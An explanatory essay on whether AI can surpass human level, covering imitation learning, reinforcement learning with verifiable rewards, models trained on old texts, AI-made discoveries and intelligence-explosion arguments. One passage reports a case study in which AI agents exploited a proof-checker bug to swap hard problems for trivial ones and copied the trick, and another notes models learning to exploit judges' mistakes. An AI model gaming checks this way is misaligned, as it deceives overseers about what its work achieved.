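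Grace (2015) argued in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* that if an AI's skills develop at different rates, then by the time it has the last human skill it will be far beyond people in many of the others. Suppose a job needs ten skills, and a system is far above people at nine but can't do the tenth. Its owner still has to employ someone. Once the system does the tenth as well as a typical person, it can do the whole job alone, at a speed and on a scale that no person could match. Even a small, gradual improvement in its skills could therefore change what it can achieve without people as suddenly as in Alexander's example. The quality of its work might still be no better than a person's if the tenth skill is the one that matters most, such as judging which problem is worth solving.

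## Does learning from human data hold AI at the human level?

Developers build a language model mainly by training it to predict text that people wrote. They show it the start of a passage and adjust its weights to make the actual next token more likely. AlphaZero overtook the best human chess players without seeing any human games, but a language model starts from trillions of words written by people who make mistakes. A perfect imitator of those people would make the same mistakes, so one might expect such models to approach human ability and then stop improving.

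### Predicting can be harder than writing

Someone who writes "8,633 = 89 × 97" can choose the two primes first and multiply them, which takes a few seconds on paper. A model that reads from left to right has to factorise 8,633 to predict what comes after the equals sign. If the primes have 300 digits each, multiplying them is still easy with a computer, but nobody knows a practical way to factorise the product on an ordinary computer. Similarly, a chemist who reports a boiling point only has to read a thermometer, but a model can predict the figure only if it has memorised it or can work it out from other facts about the molecule.

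The training task therefore has no ceiling at the human level. A model could keep improving its predictions by learning more chemistry long after it had surpassed the chemist's knowledge, though it might run out of data or computing power before it got that far. Even if a model has more knowledge than the people it learned from, its output may not show it. If you gave a perfect predictor the first ten moves of a beginner's chess game, it would continue with a beginner's moves.

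### A chess program better than its teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used chess to test one way of getting better play from a model trained to imitate people. They took about a billion games from the website Lichess, kept only those by players rated below a chosen limit, and trained small language models to predict the written record of each game, one character at a time. The training data included the moves and results, but no boards, rules or ratings. Models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 played at around 1500.

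They did so because of a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the model's choices. At temperature 1, the model plays each move as often as it expects people to. Suppose that 40% of players find the right move in some position, and the other 60% split evenly between four different blunders. At temperature 1, the model plays the right move 40% of the time. At temperature 0.5, it squares each probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 1, which gives the right move

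0.4² ÷ (0.4² + 4 × 0.15²) = 64%.

Near temperature 0, the model plays the right move almost every time, even if no single player in the data was that reliable. This works like a vote among players who make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also proved that such a vote can beat every voter when each is good at a different part of the task and guesses at the rest.

The vote fails when people share a mistake. If 60% of players make the same blunder, a low temperature makes it nearly certain. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 played no better than they did, and Zhang and colleagues found less variety in those players' moves. They suggest that random slips explain the gap between 1000-rated and 1500-rated players, but not the gap between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. They warn that a model's success at removing errors is not evidence that it can find solutions beyond any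 human expert.

### Rewarding answers that pass a check

Developers now add a stage of training that doesn't depend on imitation, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, and a program gives each attempt a 1 if the final answer is right and a 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem, so it can get the reward with a method that no person has thought of. Genewein and colleagues say that later stages of training, which often use artificial tasks with rewards, have recently begun to use as much computing as general text prediction, or more.

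This kind of training needs a reliable check. A program can compare a number with the known answer, run software against a set of tests, or verify a formal proof line by line. It can't check whether a history of the Ottoman Empire is fair, or whether a company's strategy will look wise in ten years. For such tasks, developers can have people or other models judge the output, but the model in training can learn to exploit the judges' mistakes.

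Automatic checks have weaknesses too. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, although some protested and tried to alert the organisers. As systems get better than people, such cheating will be harder to spot, because people will have fewer solutions of their own to compare with the machine's.

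A model also can't learn from rewards it never gets. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that no method of this kind can make progress if the original model never produces a correct answer. AlphaZero avoided this problem because one side sometimes wins even when both play at random. Random typing will practically never produce a proof of a hard theorem, so language models need human text to get started.

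### Does the training add new abilities?

In 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, questioned whether this training teaches models anything new. They compared models before and after it, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeded. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, the chance of solving the problem is

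1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 11% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one mathematics test, a model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems before training than after it, when given 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They concluded that the training makes a model more reliable at what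 it could already do occasionally, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did add new abilities.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the narrowing to too much practice on problems the model can already solve. Developers often give a model eight attempts at each problem. If one of the eight is right, the model's success rate on that problem is probably near 1/8, which would make it practically certain to solve the problem within 256 attempts. More practice on that problem can't widen the range of problems the model can solve, but it keeps making the model's answers more alike. In their experiment, the model went through the training problems 20 times. The last 15 rounds raised its single-attempt score on two hard tests from 37.3% to 37.7% but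 cut its 256-attempt score from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, the 256-attempt score on hard tests rose above the original model's.

They also found that, after ordinary training, the model solved some problems that the original model had failed 256 times, but failed a larger number that the original had solved. The newly solved problems are weaker evidence of new ability than they may seem, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

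*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) tracked a much smaller model, whose 256-attempt score rose from 94.5% to 96.9% during training. Bangera and Gupta still agree with Yue and colleagues, because the original model could already solve nearly everything in the test.

When a problem takes many steps, it is hard to tell a new ability from an old one that has become more reliable. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time, so it solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90%, the model will solve the problem about once in eight attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses this reasoning to argue that practice on simple parts can produce long chains of reasoning that the original model never produced.

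Other researchers have tested directly whether models learn to combine skills, with conflicting results. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues taught a model two functions, f and g, but never showed it f(g(x)). The model learned the combination from rewards alone. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models to use arithmetic to reach a target number from a few given numbers, such as making 22 from 3, 5 and 7 with 3 × 5 + 7. The models then solved puzzles with more numbers, and some whose solutions had a structure they hadn't practised.

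But *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that models made no progress on chains of three to five algebra problems unless they had first studied examples of two-problem chains. In *OMEGA* (2025), training raised a model's score on one kind of geometry problem by almost 70 percentage points, but scores stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

Qu's explanation fits most of these results. A model can learn a combination by trial and error if it knows the parts and occasionally stumbles on a complete solution. If it never finds one, it gets no reward, however well it knows the parts. A few worked examples can then enable it to learn. Qu tested this on three small models with artificial tasks, so the results may not apply to today's largest systems.

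If Yue and colleagues are right, the limit is roughly the best the original model could do in hundreds of attempts, rather than the human level. That best may be far better than the model's usual work, and better than most of the people it learned from could do.

### When the human text runs out

A shortage of human writing could also hold models back. Genewein and colleagues say that models are growing faster than the supply of useful new training text, and cite an estimate that developers could run out within this decade. Video would last longer. Developers can train models on text that other models wrote, but if they don't check that text, performance levels off or gets worse.

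Checking makes the remedy much more promising. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts at some kind of problem. If it makes 100 attempts at each of a million problems, it will produce about five million correct solutions, and a program can check all the attempts and discard the other 95 million. The next model can learn from work far better than the first model's average. AlphaZero improved through a similar loop. It searched ahead to find better moves than its neural network picked, then trained the network to pick those moves without searching.

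Genewein and colleagues list simulations as another source of data. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, for example, learned from a very large set of computer-generated tasks. Genewein and colleagues think a shortage of data may slow progress without stopping it. That seems most likely in fields such as programming, where work is easy to test.

### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, has proposed a deeper limit. His "abstraction barrier" hypothesis is that a system trained mainly on human writing can recombine the concepts in that writing but may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. People developed concepts such as force by observing and handling the world before they wrote about them, whereas a language model starts with the writing. Lerchner argues that computation alone can't close this gap, because connecting symbols to physical reality requires a being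 that has experiences.

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the idea with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as today's models get, but the text contains no scientific knowledge beyond what people had before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without concepts such as calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

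They are probably right about the model, but a person shut in the same library would fail too. In the more than two centuries between Newton's *Principia* in 1687 and general relativity in 1915, thousands of people built instruments, measured the orbits of planets and argued about the results. A fair comparison would have to give machines instruments and a similar amount of time to think.

Lerchner's claim about experience is more doubtful. AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone and presumably experiences nothing. In a 2025 study, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for patterns of play missing from human games and taught them to four grandmasters using examples. The grandmasters then did better on positions where those patterns mattered. Lerchner could reply that people had already turned chess into symbols when they wrote down its rules, whereas physicists have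 to discover the rules of nature.

If that reply is right, AI needs more access to the world, which cameras, robots and laboratories could provide. Genewein and colleagues also suggest that AI may have to form new concepts from raw sensor data and test them by experiment. Part of its progress would then depend on how fast experiments can be run.

### Models trained on old books

Several groups have started to build models like the one in the thought experiment. They have to train a new model on old text alone because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains, telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1913 doesn't reliably remove its knowledge of later events. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes one such model, TypewriterLM, which has seven billion weights. The further an event lies beyond 1913, the lower the probability TypewriterLM tends to assign to a description of it,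 whereas a modern model shows no such trend.

The largest of these models in early 2026 was talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. The researchers gave it a few short programs in Python, a programming language from 1991, and asked it to write others. In one task, they showed it a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and asked for a program that decodes it. Talkie copied the first program and changed a plus sign to a minus. All its correct answers were either one-line programs or small changes to the examples, and it did far worse than a modern model of the same design.

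Talkie shows that a model can do a little with an idea missing from its training text. Levine and colleagues have also proposed testing such models on later inventions, like the helicopter and the photocopier. They quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity.

GPT-1900, by Michael Hla, comes closer to that test. It learned from 22 billion tokens of old text. Hla then used rewards to train it to explain observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics, such as the light that hot objects give off. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, a description of one version, reports a score of 0.58 on a physics test.

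But later physics may have leaked into the training. According to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the model behind Hla's physics versions was also trained on physics texts from up to 1905. Max Planck published his explanation of the light from hot objects in 1900, so the answer could have been in GPT-1900's training data. Hla has since trained *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* on more strictly limited data. Talkie has the same problem, since it contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

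If these models never rediscover relativity, that won't prove much either, because models of their size trained on modern text don't make discoveries in physics. A proper test would need an old-text model as capable as the best current ones, and there may not be enough old text to train it. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, while Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as good as the first ChatGPT.

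Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried changing the laws of nature instead of the date. ARIA's *Can an AI scientist really discover knowledge* describes Albert, a simple AI scientist that uses instruments in simulated worlds where physics, chemistry and biology follow different laws from ours. Albert can't succeed by remembering a textbook, and this approach doesn't require finding more old books.

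### New results in mathematics and science

The most direct evidence against a ceiling would be a discovery that no person had made. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), a language model suggests changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best ones go back to the model for further changes. The schoolbook method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) takes 64 multiplications, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49 when applied twice. AlphaEvolve found a method of the same type that takes 48, though it needs complex numbers. Anyone can check it by multiplying out the formulas. Later in 2025, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a version with 48 multiplications that works without complex numbers.

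Such successes are still rare on problems that nobody has solved. In a run with a fixed budget, AI solved 2 of the 68 problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, which draws on open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The best model solves nearly all the problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4, whose answers were already known.

OpenAI has made the largest claims. In September 2026 it announced a proof that, under the Navier–Stokes equations, a smooth flow of a fluid pushed by an outside force can break down in a finite time. In October it published 722 mathematical manuscripts from the same unreleased model. Genewein and colleagues cite no source other than OpenAI for the proof or the manuscripts.

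Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Passing this check is strong evidence that a proof is valid, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript, and that the result is new and worth having. OpenAI says that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. One referee reading a manuscript a week would need about 14 years to read them all.

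Genewein and colleagues are more cautious about some other results. They mention "candidate" refutations of the exponential time hypothesis (a widely believed conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve) and a proposed proof of a conjecture about quantum computers.

Lerchner could accept all these results, because people already had the concepts of a matrix and a fluid equation. But most human research also works with existing concepts. A machine that did only that kind of research, and did it better than every human scientist, would still be far above the human level in science.

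Outside mathematics, it is often harder to tell how much of a discovery came from the machine. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* reports that AI software has designed experiments that improve on physicists' designs, with people "doing a lot of baby-sitting". In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that its model Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. According to the New York Times, a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the discovery would not be evidence that Claude can go beyond what people tell it, even if the enzymes are what Anthropic says they are.

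## Would the method that produces human-level AI also produce something better?

Harris assumes that people will go on improving their machines, but he gives no reason to think that a method good enough to reach the human level could go further. Chalmers tried to supply one in 2010. He distinguished three levels:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
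- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

Each step of his argument holds only if no war, ban or other obstacle gets in the way.

1. People will create AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So superintelligence will arrive before too long.

"Before long" again means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. The emulation and evolutionary arguments support premise 1. Chalmers calls premise 2 the extension premise and premise 3 the amplification premise.

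At the later steps, the defeaters include choices that machines make. An AI+ might decline to build a successor, either because its makers designed it that way or because it works out that a more capable successor isn't in its interest. Chalmers thinks decisions by people or machines not to continue are more likely defeaters than disasters or shortages. When he asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the US government would try to prevent AI+, most thought it wouldn't, because a foreign power would then build it first.

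In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* (2012), the philosopher Jesse Prinz objected that if the argument were sound, superintelligence would already exist. He relies on Bostrom's argument that superintelligent beings would run so many simulated worlds that most people, probably including us, would live in one. Prinz adds that our creators would probably destroy us before we built anything that could threaten them. Chalmers replied in 2012 that such beings would probably leave millions of simulations running unattended, as scientists now do overnight, and would have little to fear from them. Prinz also thinks we may destroy ourselves through disease or weapons. Chalmers can accept that, because he claims only that superintelligence will come if no defeater prevents it. But his conclusion could then be true even if superintelligence were almost certain never to exist.

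### Which methods can people extend?

Chalmers argues for premise 2 in three steps. First, people will produce AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Second, they will soon be able to improve it. Third, the improved method will yield AI+. The second and third steps follow from the definition of "extendible", so only the first is open to doubt.

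Some methods of producing intelligence aren't extendible, meaning that improving the method doesn't produce greater intelligence. Human reproduction is one example. Chalmers points out that better sex doesn't lead to more intelligent children. Brain emulation may have the same limitation. Once a simulation reproduces everything about a brain that affects its behaviour, making the simulation more accurate won't make it more intelligent. Engineers could still run it faster, make many copies or experiment with changes to it, and what they learned might lead them to an extendible method.

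Chalmers expected machine learning to be extendible, since people could improve the learning algorithm or let it learn for longer. Developers have since done both on a large scale. The computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, according to Genewein and colleagues. OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019. By 2026, better algorithms let developers match its accuracy at predicting text with about 1/700 of the original training computation, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). That is an improvement of about 2.5 times a year.

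Each further gain from extending the method takes more computing than the last, though. Developers predict how a model's errors will fall as they add computing by using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs. Suppose the avoidable part of the error falls in proportion to computing raised to the power −0.05. Ten times as much computing then removes about 11% of that part, and halving it takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much. If computing grew fourfold each year, that would take ten years. Small reductions in this error have often accompanied large gains in what models can do, but Genewein and colleagues warn that simple scaling laws sometimes break down and that the gains eventually level off.

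The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that a small extension is enough to get from AI to AI+, and that he expects more intelligent systems to find new methods for the rest of the way. The extension may be larger than he suggests, because it has to cover the whole range from an average person to the best. Chess programs took decades to cross a comparable range, though Chalmers does allow decades for this step.

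An opponent could also claim that human-level intelligence happens to be the most that people can create. Chalmers finds this implausible, and the history of chess programs supports him, since their ratings rose at nearly the same pace after they passed the best human players as before.

### From slightly better to far better

Premise 3 is Good's intelligence explosion, set out step by step. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ and AI₀ its creators, who are probably people. If AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀, it should be able to design a system, AI₂, that is more intelligent than anything AI₀ could design. AI₂ should then be able to design a still more intelligent AI₃, and so on. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, AI₄₉ will be more than 100 times as intelligent as AI₀.

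Chalmers assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis. He admits that it may be false. The gains in intelligence might instead halve with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, for a total gain of only about 21%.

A teacher in one of his audiences at Berkeley offered a parody that shows how easily such a thesis can fail. It defines a superteacher as one who surpasses every existing teacher. Since training teachers is part of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably be a 'teaching explosion'", yet few people expect one. A teacher who is 10% better than another doesn't necessarily produce pupils who teach 10% better, and every pupil's brain has a limited capacity, whereas an AI designer can at least change the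 capacity of what it designs.

Chalmers's main evidence for proportionality is that small differences between people can have large effects on what they design. His example is that Turing designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, raises two objections. First, this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it can't show that proportionality would hold through a long series of improvements. Second, Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

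Chalmers can avoid the second fault by dropping the word "intelligence". His argument needs only an ability, such as programming, that machines can use to create machines with more of it, and another ability we care about that increases along with it. Thorstad notes that Turing's computers could not design anything. Current language models, however, write software, including software for training their successors. It is uncertain how much else would improve along with programming, since an explosion in the ability to write efficient code might bring better science but do little for diplomacy.

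### How much growth would an explosion need?

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the claim that it would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent. Even exponential growth may be too slow for that, since something that grows at 2% a year takes almost 350 years to become a thousand times larger. Many advocates therefore expect hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

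Thorstad considers such claims extraordinary and thinks they need much stronger evidence than anyone has given. Rapid growth often slows well before it reaches the level a formula predicts. World population grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a model published in 1960 predicted it would become infinite by 2026. The population is now a little over eight billion and growing more slowly.

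He also argues that performance grows much more slowly than the resources used to achieve it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential growth in computing produced only linear gains in chess ratings, Go ratings, and weather prediction.

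The board games are weaker evidence than they seem, because Elo ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in those odds. Chalmers had similarly noted that if his proportionality thesis is true on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly be false on another, such as a logarithmic version of the first. Comparing growth rates is therefore of little use until both sides agree on what they are measuring.

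In *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to Thorstad and other critics, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety, but they also defend the strong version, using a mathematical model of the conditions for rapid growth. Thorstad's own text leaves room for something like the weak version, since he says that diminishing returns may not be a severe obstacle to research that goes only "a hop, skip or jump" beyond current knowledge. A system only that far beyond the best human scientists would still be superhuman, though it would fall well short of Chalmers's comparison with a mouse.

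### Has civilisation been running this loop all along?

Chollet argued in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, that a machine couldn't set off an intelligence explosion by improving itself. He thinks intelligence depends on the body and surroundings it develops in. A human brain put into an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days, and children who grow up without human company don't develop human intelligence. Exceptionally intelligent people don't take over the world, because their circumstances limit what they can do. No individual could build a human-level AI, because that takes a civilisation with books, computers and millions of specialists. Chollet therefore expects that a single AI couldn't build one better than itself.

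He argues that civilisation is already a self-improving system, since people use their tools to make better tools. Yet science advances at a roughly steady pace. He says physicists made about as much progress from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950. When one part of such a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks, and communication between the parts gets harder as the system grows.

In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky responds to Chollet's essay passage by passage. He most often asks why the same reasoning wouldn't apply to chimpanzees. They too depend on their bodies and surroundings, and the cleverest chimpanzee has no remarkable power over the others, yet humans still went far beyond them. He argues that human brains vary too little to show what a brain 100 times larger or a million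 times faster could do.

He also argues that one machine can outdo a civilisation. People developed the game of Go over thousands of years, with books and schools of players, but AlphaGo Zero surpassed all of them after playing against itself for three days. In 1999 Kasparov beat a team of thousands of chess players, who discussed their moves online with help from four young masters. Large groups of people combine their abilities so inefficiently that a single strong mind can sometimes beat them.

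But designing AI is much less self-contained than playing Go or chess. AlphaGo Zero could get the result of a game as soon as the game ended, while someone who designs a new way of training a large model has to train one to find out whether the method works. Chollet's argument is stronger here than in his remarks about octopuses. Yudkowsky accepts that experiments would limit the speedup. He imagines AI researchers thinking 1,000 times faster while running their experiments on ordinary computers, and guesses that progress might speed up only 50 times, which would still fit 50 years of work into one.

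Yudkowsky broadly agrees that science has advanced at a steady pace recently, but he blames human bureaucracy. Neither explanation takes into account the more basic fact that the number of scientists has grown enormously. If far more people produce about the same progress each decade, the average scientist must be producing less. What this implies for AI depends on whether AI researchers would multiply faster than the problems got harder.

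### A model of the loop

A simple model makes that comparison exact. Suppose a company has replaced all its human AI researchers with AI systems and never adds more computers. The AI researchers work on making software more efficient. Whenever they double its efficiency, the same computers can run twice as many of them. Assume twice as many researchers do twice as much research.

Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles once. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one. But twice as many researchers are now doing it, so

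time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2.

If r = 1.3, each doubling takes 1.70 times as much research as the one before. With twice the researchers, each doubling takes 1.70 ÷ 2 = 0.85 times as long, or 15% less time. If r = 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much research and, with twice the researchers, 35% more time. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

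| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Total for ten (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 10 months | 6 months | 3 months | 5.4 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 16 months | 39 months | 14.5 years | 54 years |

If r stayed at 1.3, efficiency would become infinite after less than seven years. That can't happen, because every task takes at least some computation, so r must eventually fall. A real system could follow the top row for a while at most.

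With r at 0.7, there is no explosion, but the AI researchers still achieve a thousandfold gain without any new computers or human help. Such diminishing returns therefore count against a sudden jump to superintelligence much more than against reaching it after further work.

The results depend heavily on the assumption about researchers working side by side. Two teams may try the same idea, and copies of one system are likely to share its blind spots. Suppose doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only 41%, so that output grows as the square root of their number. Then even with r at 1.3, each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. A commenter on Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's draft objected that identical copies don't bring new ideas and backgrounds the way extra human researchers do. Kirk-Giannini answered that copies of a talented engineer, Ava, could retrain and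 come up with new ideas, and that a company that keeps hiring people has to settle for less talented ones. The commenter agreed that a few copies of Ava would help, but thought a large company staffed entirely by them would be "a literal groupthink factory".

The assumption of a fixed stock of computers has the opposite effect. Companies keep buying more and better chips, which would shorten the doubling times in every row.

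Nobody has measured r for a company run like this, so researchers estimate it from the history of human research. In 2025 Davidson and his colleague Tom Houlden used a central estimate of 1.2 and considered anything from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson cite work by Ege Erdil and colleagues on linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best plan under given constraints. The commenter read that paper as giving a central estimate of 1.08, with a 90% range of 0.82 to 2.42, while Kirk-Giannini preferred a simpler calculation from the same paper that gives 1.66. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether r is above or below 1, and the outcomes in the table depend heavily on which it is.

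### What would slow automated research?

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that good ideas are getting harder to find in many fields. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. His main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The research needed to keep up that pace rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. In drug research, the number of US approvals per billion dollars spent fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that AIs doing research would face the same difficulty, because it lies in the problem, whoever works on it.

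He is right about that, but his example supports his conclusion less than it seems to. The number of transistors doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, so an 18-fold rise in effort means only about 14% more effort for each doubling. In the model above, that corresponds to an r of about 5. If every doubling had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated dramatically. It didn't because chips can't design chips on their own, so people had to supply the extra effort. Progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, as long as the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

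A shortage of computing for experiments may be harder to overcome. AI companies use much of their computing power to test ideas. If 100,000 AI researchers have to share the computers that 1,000 people used before, each gets a hundredth as much. They could choose their experiments more carefully, and more efficient software reduces the computing each experiment needs. But some methods that work on small models fail on large ones, and training a large one may be the only way to find out. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has depended on growth in computing, so efficiency might not keep improving as fast with a fixed stock of computers.

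As Thorstad points out, any part of the work that AI can't speed up will hold back the rest. In AI research, that part might be building a chip factory, waiting for a power station or getting a manager's approval.

Researchers also have to know whether a new system is better than the old one. Suppose a change to the training method improves a model's score from 50% to 51%. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance typically moves the score by about 1.6 points, so the improvement would be hard to detect. A test with 10,000 questions would reduce that to half a point. But when systems are better than people, it's hard to write 10,000 questions that are difficult enough and still have answers someone can confirm. A score of 98% on the hardest available mathematics test leaves almost no room to measure anything better. If the new system is supposed to be better at running year-long projects, a direct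 test takes a year. AI could help build the tests, but any mistake it shared with the new system would go unnoticed.

### How much AI research does AI do now?

AI companies already use AI to develop AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude accounted for over 80% of the code merged into the company's products and systems in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and the estimate relies on ratings made by Anthropic's own models.

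Neither figure measures how much faster research is going. If the 26% is a share of working time, cutting that time to zero would let the same staff do at most 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as much work. Writing code is only one part of research. OpenAI announced in September that its systems could do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days, but according to Help Net Security, people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that ran for four to eight hours.

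Independent evidence points to weaknesses in AI agents' judgment. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Although two cases can't establish a general limit, they fit the warning in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that better performance on general tasks may not improve the particular research activities that are holding development back.

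Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, tried to work out whether the loop is strong enough for AI progress to keep speeding up without any growth in human labour, computing or other outside resources. More efficient algorithms usually make the next improvement harder to find, but they also make AI more capable, which helps with finding it. The acceleration sustains itself if a 1% rise in efficiency raises the rate of improvement by more than 1% after adding both effects together. For example, if growing difficulty reduces the rate by 0.5%, more capable AI has to raise it by more than 1.5%.

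One analysis measures AI's ability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. By its calculation, each one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. It estimates that the gain per point since the launch of coding agents is about 9%. Over ten points, a 15% gain per point would make research about four times as productive, while a 9% gain would make it about 2.4 times as productive. On this estimate, AI is already speeding up its own development, but not enough to keep the acceleration going without more people and computers.

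The 9% is a rough figure based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and such reports can be badly wrong. In a 2025 experiment by the research institute METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. They were using much older tools, so the experiment doesn't show whether today's reports are too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues also find that the effect has been getting stronger, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

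Even if an acceleration began, it might be narrow. AI could become extremely good at making training more efficient, where it can measure success quickly, without improving as much at law, medicine or running a company. The acceleration could also stop once the easy gains ran out. To narrow the estimates, Cunningham and colleagues would like AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of their technical advances came from AI.

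## How much more could a far more intelligent system achieve?

The warnings of Harris, Yudkowsky and Soares require both that machines become far more intelligent than people and that the extra intelligence lets them do far more in the world. The second may not follow from the first. A system might understand the atmosphere better than any meteorologist and still be unable to forecast rain much further ahead.

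### Intelligence and power

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people who worry about superintelligence should focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. People owe most of their power to technology. Someone born 20,000 years ago had much the same brain as a modern engineer but couldn't cross an ocean in a day. On this view, people who use AI can already do far more than biology alone allows, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with its help.

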